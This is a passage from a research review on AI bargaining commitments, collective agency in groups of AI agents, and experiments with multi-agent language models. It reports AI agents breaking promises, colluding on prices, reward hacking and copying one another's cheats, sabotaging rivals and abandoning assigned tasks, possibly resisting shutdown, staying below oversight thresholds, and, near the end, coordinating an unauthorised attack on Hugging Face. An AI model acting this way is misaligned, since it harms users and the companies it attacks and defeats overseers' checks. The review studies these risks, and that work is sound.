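Agents may also favor different improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several methods on randomly generated two-player games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games per size. Side payments made improvements more common and more valuable, especially when combined with the symbolic round. But side payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

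*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that bargain as usual but propose a less harmful outcome if bargaining fails. It gives conditions under which each agent would choose such a program out of self-interest. No agent then ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands, even if the agents initially prefer different improvements. According to a summary of the result, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the main conditions are that every commitment is fully credible, the agents hold certain beliefs about each other, and they commit independently.

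Under the last condition, no agent can influence another by announcing its commitment first, which excludes a central part of the commitment race. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not need this condition, but says that this needs more careful checking.

DiGiovanni warns that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, expecting to deflect any threats later, has little reason to keep those demands moderate. A hasty commitment could therefore permanently rule out the improvement. Developers might also rule it out by accident. For example, if they forbade an AI system from changing its goals without human approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal during a conflict when no human was available.

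### Commitments that bind after a delay

Another proposal is to give every commitment a trial period. For example, a shared registry could record when each commitment arrives and keep it from becoming binding for the first minute. Before its minute ends, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that registered later could make its decision depend on the other's.

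If Alice and Bob both commit to going straight, but Alice registers her commitment one second earlier, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves and they don't crash. The delay also gives agents time to discover less obvious clashes, such as two different definitions of fairness. The decisions have to stay sealed. Otherwise, agents could enter another race to be the first to prove that they won't withdraw.

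The agents must all trust the registry's clock, and commitments made outside the registry must be less credible or have greater drawbacks. Otherwise an agent could avoid the delay by binding itself elsewhere. An agent might also get around the seal by announcing its decision publicly and paying a reliable third party to submit it.

The agents would still race to register first, since the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. This race is much less dangerous if the later agent yields, but it may have a reason not to. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed. But a rival that knew of this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer a commitment it cannot revoke, even if a delay would give it the chance to yield.

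### Automated retaliation and human bargainers

The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, is a real example of a partly automated commitment. It was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Once the leaders had activated it, the system would allow retaliation if it lost contact with the high command and detected signs of nuclear explosions. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Special rockets would then transmit launch orders to the surviving missile forces.

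Perimeter shows that a government was willing to automate part of a catastrophic threat. It is weaker evidence for commitment races, because the Soviet government kept the system secret, and a threat cannot make an opponent yield if the opponent doesn't know about it. One explanation for Perimeter is that it let Soviet leaders wait when a warning was uncertain, because they knew retaliation would still be possible. If so, the commitment reduced the pressure to act early.

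Laboratory evidence on people is also mixed. Chlaß and Miettinen's pairs mostly avoided clashes, but an experiment on pre-trial bargaining found another pressure to commit. Sellers could bind themselves to pay a penalty if they lost at trial. Those with strong cases did so more often, and fewer disputes went to trial. But when sellers declined this option, buyers sometimes rejected generous offers. When commitments are available, a party that declines to make one may seem to be hiding something.

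### Experiments with language models

The earliest relevant experiments let language models make enforceable contracts. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) let GPT-4 agents propose contracts requiring anyone who acted selfishly to pay the others. If the other agents accepted, software collected the payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts raised the average score from 10 to 30. In a game about contributing to a common fund, they raised it from 12 to 16.8, and the agents contributed the full amount in 80% of runs. In a harder game about harvesting apples without exhausting the supply, the average rose from 2.58 to 3.43.

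These results come from only five or ten runs per condition. They also concern agreements that needed other agents' consent, whereas agents in a commitment race bind themselves without it. The software chose at random which agent could propose a contract in each round, so no agent could gain by moving early. The agents did worse when they had more freedom in designing contracts, including whom to approach and how long the terms would last.

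Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, came closer to program equilibrium. They first asked models to read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent for ten turns. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. That is impressive, but an error rate of about one in eight would be dangerous if an irrevocable commitment depended on the prediction.

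Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running on Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. Each run had ten rounds, and in every round the programs played ten turns of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The programs could read each other's code, and the agents could study their opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Agents instructed to deceive gained only moderately from cooperative ones.

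The programs relied most on reading each other's code in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple strategies that reciprocated cooperation. This suggests that much of the cooperation came from ordinary repeated play, which does not require programs to read each other's code. Unlike Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma also offers no advantage to committing first, because an agent that commits to defecting gives its opponent no reason to cooperate.

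Experiments on unenforced promises show why binding commitments matter. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often language models broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of several games. In a game called Diners, a GPT model broke 97% of its commitments and a Claude model broke 27%. In a game about contributing to a public good, the share the GPT model broke fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last. A model's record in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will keep its commitments in another, or even later in the same game.

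*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models readily broke public promises when they could gain from it. But the experimenters had written the promises, and a model may treat such a promise as less binding than one it made itself. Neither experiment tested agents that could not back out.

The 2026 study of surrogate goals by Oesterheld and colleagues tested how models respond to threats in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and checked whether the model gave in equally often to both kinds of threat. They compared a simple instruction, additional training and a three-step procedure in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat and responds to the translation. They also tried a version of the procedure with special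 training for the translation step.

Additional training and the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple instruction. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on other behavior. But the experiment used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers had to adjust their prompts to get useful responses. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The threats were also part of a written scenario, so the experiment didn't test whether a second agent would trust the surrogate goal or which threat it would make.

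The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes initial tests of whether models are willing to make unwise commitments, specifically ones that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with a lot of background material. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for the social behavior of AI agents, includes a game of Chicken with messages and a contract with a penalty for breaking it, but these are separate tasks, so the agents do not play Chicken with binding commitments.

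None of these experiments let AI agents choose when to commit, and a search found no others that did, although one may exist. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) explores this choice in theory. Its agents can commit at any time, keep thinking, or open and close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. An agent might close its channel to show a rival that an early demand would not influence it, but the rival might do the same. Whether real AI agents would use these options to avoid a clash or to get ahead of each other is still untested.

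## When does a group of AI agents count as an agent with its own goals?

Hammond and colleagues count a group as having a goal if assuming that goal helps predict what the group does. Termite colonies pass this test, and so do some pairs of simple AI components in which neither component shares the pair's goal. A group can therefore have goals of its own. Theory gives much weaker support to the claims that groups of advanced AI agents will develop such goals without anyone designing them to, or that the goals will be dangerous. Groups of agents can also cause serious harm without any collective goal.

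### Abilities, capabilities and goals

A group can do more than any of its members simply because their abilities add up. Ten agents that can each check 100 documents an hour can check 1,000 together, but the group has no new kind of ability.

An emergent capability is something a group can do that no member can do alone. Hammond and colleagues give the example of separate narrow AI systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals. If these systems were linked in an automated cycle of testing and revision, they might design dangerous compounds well beyond what any one of them could design alone.

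An emergent goal is an aim that a group has but its members don't. In another of Hammond and colleagues' examples, each moderation bot on a social network tries only to increase engagement or to filter out unwanted content. Together, the bots might steadily shift users' political views.

Evidence that a group has a new capability is not evidence that it has a new goal, because even a very capable group may have no goal beyond the task its user set. A group may also push towards an outcome without being good at reaching it.

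### What the termite mound supports

The predictive test, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, does not require the group to be conscious or have a plan. An observer who assumes that a termite colony aims to build a mound can predict that the colony will repair a hole in it, whichever termites are nearby.

The test can be too easy to pass. After a football match, the crowd behaves as if it wanted to empty the stadium, but an observer could predict the same thing from each person's wish to go home. A stricter version would require the group's goal to predict something that the members' own goals do not. The termite colony also passes this version, since an observer could not predict a mound from what any single termite seems to want.

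The mound shows that the members of a group need not want or understand what the group is doing, so checking each AI agent's goals separately could miss a goal of the group. But the example does not show that groups of AI agents will have goals of their own, because most such groups lack a colony's evolutionary history.

### When a group's judgments differ from its members'

To stay consistent, a group may have to adopt a position that most of its members reject. Suppose three AI agents vote on whether a software update is safe, whether it is needed, and whether it is both.

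| | Safe (p) | Needed (q) | Safe and needed (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The group contradicts itself even though each agent is consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. As List explains, the philosopher Philip Pettit later argued that any group may face this "discursive dilemma" when it forms collective judgments.

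The group can restore consistency by voting only on p and q and deducing the rest. It will then conclude that the update is both safe and needed, although two of its three members disagree. If there were three conditions and each agent rejected a different one, the group would accept each one by two votes to one and would then have to accept a conclusion that every member rejects.

The dilemma illustrates an impossibility theorem that List and Pettit published in 2002, as they explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004). According to the theorem, no procedure can always give a group a complete and consistent set of judgments if it has to work for every combination of consistent individual judgments, count all members equally, and settle each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. A group that has to be consistent may therefore need to hold some views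 that its members' votes on those questions do not determine.

In the example, the group's judgments still depend on its members, because their votes on p and q determine everything it concludes. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and concludes that the dilemma bears on how to design institutions, not on whether groups have minds. The dilemma shows how a group could act on a belief that most of its members reject, but not how it could acquire a new goal.

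The dilemma may also be uncommon among similar agents. If three agents each answer yes or no to p and q independently and with equal probability, the dilemma arises about 9% of the time. Agents running on copies of one model would probably agree more often, so it would arise less often among them.

### When a group has no coherent preferences

Voting can also leave a group without any stable preference. Suppose three agents must choose between plans A, B and C. Agent 1 ranks them A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

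If the group starts with plan C and can pay a small fee to switch to a plan it prefers, it will switch to B, then to A, then back to C, having paid three fees and gained nothing. If it instead votes between two plans and then between the winner and the third, the third plan always wins. The agent that sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome, so an observer would learn more from that agent's goals than from any supposed group goal.

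List and Pettit note that their result parallels the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the difficulty of combining preferences. A group that votes becomes an agent only if something, such as a fixed procedure, a coordinating agent or training for a shared reward, keeps its judgments and choices consistent. Copies of one model might agree without any of these, but the group's goals would then be its members' goals.

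### Testing for agency by intervention

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition excludes systems whose predictable behaviour is an accident. For example, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

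In their main example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets it the cheese in 70% of trials. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and the mouse learns to go left, its behaviour depends on where its actions lead. The experimenters can then make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

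Whether a system passes the test can depend on what counts as part of it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't change its behavior, so it fails. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues make much the same point about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. For a group of AI agents, the part that adapts might include the developers who retrain them.

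Kenton and colleagues also analyse a pair of components called an actor and a critic. The critic rates the available actions and aims only to make its ratings match the actual rewards. The actor aims only to pick the action with the highest rating. Suppose action A earns a reward of 2 and action B earns 5. Once the critic has learned these values, the actor picks B. If the two rewards are then swapped, the critic learns the new values and the actor switches to A.

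The actor and critic together seek high rewards, although the critic alone seeks accuracy and the actor alone seeks high ratings. Kenton and colleagues found two agents when they modelled the components separately, but when they modelled the pair as a unit, they found one agent with an incentive to influence its surroundings to obtain reward. This is a clear case of a group having a goal that neither member has. But engineers designed the pair to seek reward, so it is weak evidence about groups that form by accident.

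The test has two weaknesses when applied to groups. The decisions and goals it identifies depend on which variables the researcher includes in the model. It also classifies a human and a robot with a shared goal as a single agent, so it cannot distinguish a team from an individual.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) develop a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. They compare hypothetical mice that pursue the cheese with varying competence, and choose the one whose behaviour best predicts the real mouse's moves.

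The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss. Here it is −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. At 0.19, a typical move is about 1.2 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under chance, and a typical sequence of 20 moves is about 47 times as probable.

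Now suppose there are two such mice, each seeking its own cheese. If the supposed goal is to get as much cheese as possible between them, the pair scores 0.39, although neither mouse cares about the other's cheese. A high score therefore does not show that a goal belongs to the group. To show that, researchers would have to compare the group's supposed goal with the members' own goals, not only with chance.

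The score also depends heavily on which outcomes researchers measure, so a group may score low because they left out the one it was pursuing. An easy goal can also lower the score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, agents that pursued the target perfectly scored lower on that goal, because many other ways of behaving would also have done well. For large groups, the calculation may become infeasible, since even twenty agents with two options each have more than a million possible joint actions.

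*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies groups directly, but it measures how well agents serve their principals rather than whether the group has its own goals. It separates each agent's alignment and competence from two properties of the group: how similar the agents' preferences are and how well they work together.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 points and a coast road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each car 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4. If they took different roads on half their trips and both took the motorway on the rest, they would average 3.5, which gives them a collective capability of 0.5.

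Sourbut and colleagues prove that nearly all the possible benefit can be lost even when every agent is competent and faithful to its principal. But their measures do not assign a goal to the group. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues still listed extending causal measures to collective goals as future work, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* has since taken up the subject.

### Harm without a collective goal

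Andrew Critch argued in 2021 that AI could lead to human extinction without any single agent being the cause. His post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out each step. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People can also take turns leading without changing the destination.

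In Critch's main example, the "Production Web", companies adopt AI that automates management, and those that hold back lose ground to competitors. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster until regulators cannot keep up, and then use up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need to survive. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep pace, but the ending stays the same because competition drives every version. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the particular agents do.

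On a loose reading of Dennett's test, such an economy might count as having the goal of increasing production. Critch advises against treating the process as an agent because he thinks the confusion would outweigh any benefit. He argues that making each AI system safe may not be enough if competition penalises every company that holds back, so he also recommends reducing competitive pressure.

Loyal agents can still leave all their principals worse off, as the restaurant assistants did. So even if each company's AI faithfully serves its shareholders, the AIs may together destroy what those shareholders need to live. If each company keeps the profit from its own pollution while all of them share the damage, each can gain by polluting even though they all lose once everyone does it.

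People have often dealt with such problems through laws and agreements, so Critch's argument depends on governments failing to do so here. He says they might fail because countries with looser rules would attract more of the automated companies and put pressure on the rest. The stories show how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

### General intelligence in a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of narrower agents. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and it calls the network version "patchwork AGI".

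The argument is largely economic. The most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialist agents with different skills and tools. Shared communication standards let these agents find one another and divide up work. For example, one agent could coordinate the writing of a financial report while others search for company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends. The group might then develop general intelligence gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating program.

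People might not notice at first that a group had become an agent, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring whether networks routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member can solve alone. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

Specialists' skills do not always combine well. If four agents each do their part of a report correctly 90% of the time and nobody catches their mistakes, the whole report is right only 66% of the time. One premise of the argument has also weakened. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models can now handle much longer tasks, so a single agent might become general before a network does.

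Even if the hypothesis is right, it is mainly about capabilities. The agents writing the financial report have a goal because a user gave them one. A network could perform every human task for thousands of separate customers without pursuing a goal of its own. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that groups may have motivations distinct from their members', and cite List and Pettit's work on group agents. But the discursive dilemma supports only the claim that a group's judgments can be distinct from its members'.

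### From a collective goal to a dangerous one

A collective goal might emerge by accident through mutual dependence. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents might come to rely on one another so heavily that the group acts to preserve itself. Suppose three agents need each other's work to finish their tasks. Each has a reason to keep the others running, so together they might resist the shutdown of any member, even if none values its own survival. This incentive follows from the assumptions, but agents may not act on it, or may ask a person for a replacement instead. If they did resist, the problem for whoever wanted to shut them down would be the same with or without a collective goal, but the agents' individual goals would be enough to explain the resistance.

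The goal also has to last. People can replace agents, change their instructions or end their task. A termite colony keeps building as individual termites die, but a temporary team of AI agents may have nothing that preserves its aims. If successful groups of agents were copied as units, selection among groups could provide that stability, as it did when single cells evolved into multicellular organisms.

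A lasting collective goal could still be harmless. Agents that maintain a shared software project might keep improving it long after their instructions stopped including it. The main argument for expecting danger is that power and self-preservation are useful for many different goals. Hammond and colleagues point out that both could be useful to a group even when they don't help its individual members. This argument is strongest for capable groups that plan far ahead, and much weaker for groups with narrow or short-lived aims.

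Finally, the group has to get past human control. Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see the interactions between agents and regulate them, for example by limiting communication, charging fees for risky activity or halting trading after a sudden change. But they also warn that agents may learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger intervention, or overwhelm human reviewers with requests.

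This advantage also requires someone to monitor the network as a whole. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes institutions for economies of AI agents. It acknowledges that its system monitors individual agents and unusual interactions between pairs, but does not analyse the wider network for clusters that may be forming a more capable whole.

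## What have experiments on groups of language models shown about collective agency?

Groups of language models can coordinate without communicating, fix prices, persuade one another of wrong answers and spread cheating from one agent to another. In a few experiments, a group did something that none of its members could do alone. In others, the members' abilities merely added up, or the group did worse than a single agent would. None of the main experiments shows a goal that belongs to the group, because the agents' own instructions and tendencies are enough to explain the results.

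### A guessing game that rewards different roles

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a game in which agents do badly if they all behave alike. Each agent guesses a whole number, and the group wins when the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot talk, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing. If the target is 63 and there are ten agents, some have to guess higher than others, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten.

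Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also received a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl used information decomposition to test whether the ten agents in a group were doing more than guessing separately. Suppose two agents each guess high or low, and the total is right only if their guesses differ. Predicting the outcome requires knowing both guesses, because one alone leaves the odds at 50–50. The two guesses therefore carry complementary information, or synergy. If the agents always guessed alike, the second guess would be redundant because the first would already reveal it.

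One of Riedl's tests measures how well the group's current error predicts its error in the next round, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts that next error. A positive score means the total carries information that the separate guesses do not account for. The test is strict because it subtracts information that all ten agents share ten times. A second test looks for synergy in pairs of agents, and a third measures how well the guesses of three agents predict the group's next error.

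Random data can produce positive scores, so Riedl compared the results with versions of the same games scrambled in two ways. The first swapped guesses between agents, which destroys any stable division of roles. The second shifted each agent's guesses in time, which keeps the agent's own habits but breaks its coordination with the others.

Synergy exceeded these baselines in all three conditions. But about 3.5% of individual games passed the first test at the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The finding therefore depends on pooling hundreds of games, and the test cannot reliably identify which groups coordinated.

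Synergy alone was also a poor sign of common purpose. The plain groups clearly showed synergy, but three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error only in groups whose agents had been told to think about the others. These groups also had the most stable differences between members. Even there, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best two among them, so alignment between pairs was enough to explain the coordination.

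Groups' win rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl found broadly similar results with three other large models, but groups of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

The experiment shows a pattern of coordination that exists only at the level of the group. It does not show that a group is more capable than a single agent, and Riedl does not claim that it is. A single agent that controlled the total could find the target by repeatedly halving the range, and larger groups found the game harder. The group also did not acquire a goal, since every agent's instructions already included hitting the target.

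### Price-fixing, alliances and bad verdicts

Riedl's agents all had the same goal. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Yue Huang and colleagues, also examines agents with competing interests. In one experiment, three sellers offered identical goods that cost them 10 each, and they could exchange public messages. In each of ten rounds, the seller with the lowest price won. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed high.

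The sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when they were told to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were also given a patient, reward-seeking persona. Five runs per condition are too few to show that the persona mattered. If the three collusive runs in the last two conditions had been distributed at random, all three would fall in the same condition one time in six.

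Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that newer models collude much more readily. Groups of three to eight sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched prices to the penny through a public list.

Each seller had instructions to maximise its own profit, and high prices serve that aim as long as the others keep to them, so high prices alone don't show that the sellers shared a group goal. The last round of a game with a known end would be more informative. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so a seller that cares only about its own profit gains by undercutting the others. Holding its price would suggest that it was serving the group.

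Huang and colleagues also had three agents compete for one processor. Each needed six hours for a first stage and four for a second. Only 20 hours were available at a low price, and no agent could afford the second stage at the higher price that followed. An agent that had finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue, but not itself. In four of six runs, agent A moved C ahead of B. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to keep promoting each other, and both finished while B did not. An $80 fee made the alliance short-lived.

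This is a modest group capability. If all three agents had kept their places, their first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, leaving too few for any agent's second stage. By cooperating, A and C each finished a job that neither could have finished alone. Their own goal of making a profit explains why they cooperated.

Other experiments tested groups that had to reach a judgment. In one, seven agents collected popular news coverage, three checked specialist sources, and a summary agent decided whether a story was true. The story was false, but the summary agent called it true at the end of six of ten runs. In another, a moderator had to choose between two remedies for a faulty phone. When its initial preference conflicted with the majority's, it switched to the majority's choice in three of four runs where the majority was right and in all four where the majority was wrong.

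Deference to authority had an even stronger effect. Five agents prepared a medical treatment plan in sequence. The second gave the correct plan, but the third, playing a senior doctor with built-in biases, recommended a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the later agents had no information about the doctor's standing, and wrong in all ten when their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced.

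In these cases, the group's answer was worse than those of its best-informed members. But a single agent made each final decision, so the results show how that agent weighs what others tell it, not that the group has beliefs of its own. Researchers also tested whether two agents running on a small model could pass a secret number past a third agent that was monitoring them, and the two agents failed in all ten runs.

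Anthropic tested groups of four agents that decided by vote. Each agent held some facts that the others lacked, and these favoured the right option, while the facts they all shared favoured the wrong one. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had enough information between their members but failed to use it.

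### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested whether one agent's misconduct changes the conduct of others. It reports 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance, involving 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade.

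In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The rates below come from several experiments, all of which used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
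| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

In teams with an empty record, where agents had no example of cheating to copy, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record but not the sentence.

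Vaid suggests two reasons why accepted cheats spread so easily. Agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat less often after an audit reversed its acceptance. The record also shows agents how to pass, since it contains the only code that does. That would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

To study how cheating spreads on a larger scale, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents' own behaviour partly determined who had a cheating neighbour, so this comparison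 is weaker causal evidence than the experiments in which Vaid controlled the record.

Each agent was trying to get its own code to pass, and copied a method that worked. As with the football crowd leaving the stadium, the members' own aims are enough to predict the result, so this kind of spread does not amount to a shared goal. To show a group goal, the agents would have to do something their own aims don't predict, such as giving up their own success to keep the cheat in circulation, or finding a new way to cheat on behalf of teammates when someone blocked the old one.

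Several of Vaid's results are better explained by imitation. Agents cheated about as often when the cheater sent a message recommending its approach (53 of 84) as when it didn't (54 of 84). Warnings from honest agents limited cheating in the networks to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Models also differed in how susceptible they were to bad examples. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model that resists bad examples in one setting may therefore not resist them in another.

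### What large teams add

Companies now run large groups of agents because they expect a group to achieve more than one agent can. Anthropic tested this by giving 45 agents a shared forum and asking them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents ran on Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

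The coordinated group found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the areas that the separate agents had been told to search, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. The coordinated agents built tools and specialised, and both groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so coordination changed what the agents found. The experiment does not show that coordination made them more capable for the same amount of work.

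Teams did worse when their members depended on one another. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Agents running on older models often produced conflicting changes that nobody merged. Most newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files, and only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high rate of completed changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

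Agents that share a model can also make the same choice without coordinating, and an observer who saw only the result might infer a common plan. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

A scientific search announced in September 2026 is a more impressive example of organised work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd enzyme, analysed it and filed a report. Human scientists then tested the finding in the laboratory. The pattern and enzyme form a system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial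 defence that scientists adapted for editing genes, but its function was still unknown in October.

Credit for the discovery is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, told reporters that he and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for their work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Anthropic's claim concerns the pattern beside the enzyme, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the company acknowledged earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme itself.

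Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction, but the biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists and other specialists.

However this dispute ends, the case is evidence of organised capability, not of a collective goal, because the scientists chose what to look for. Much of the benefit may also have come from adding up separate searches. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work, which would take one agent more than two years. Without a comparison with the same number of agents searching separately, nobody can tell how much their organisation contributed.

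### Groups that override or outlast their members

A group would look more like an agent if its decisions could override its members' aims. Anthropic found a possible example when it gave three agents contradictory tasks. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The agents often sabotaged one another, and some locked their rivals out. But 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents agreed to test which version ran best, and the losers abandoned the task their user had given them.

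The group had adopted a procedure, and its members obeyed the result even when it went against their instructions. This comes closer to collective agency than copying does. Still, each agent had its own reason to accept the contest, since the alternative was an endless fight. One agent also favoured the contest because it expected its language to win.

A group's purpose might also survive the loss of its members. The closest case is an accident rather than an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a very difficult cybersecurity task. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.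 When the agent that had created the board began to run out of computing budget, it handed its accumulated work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others.

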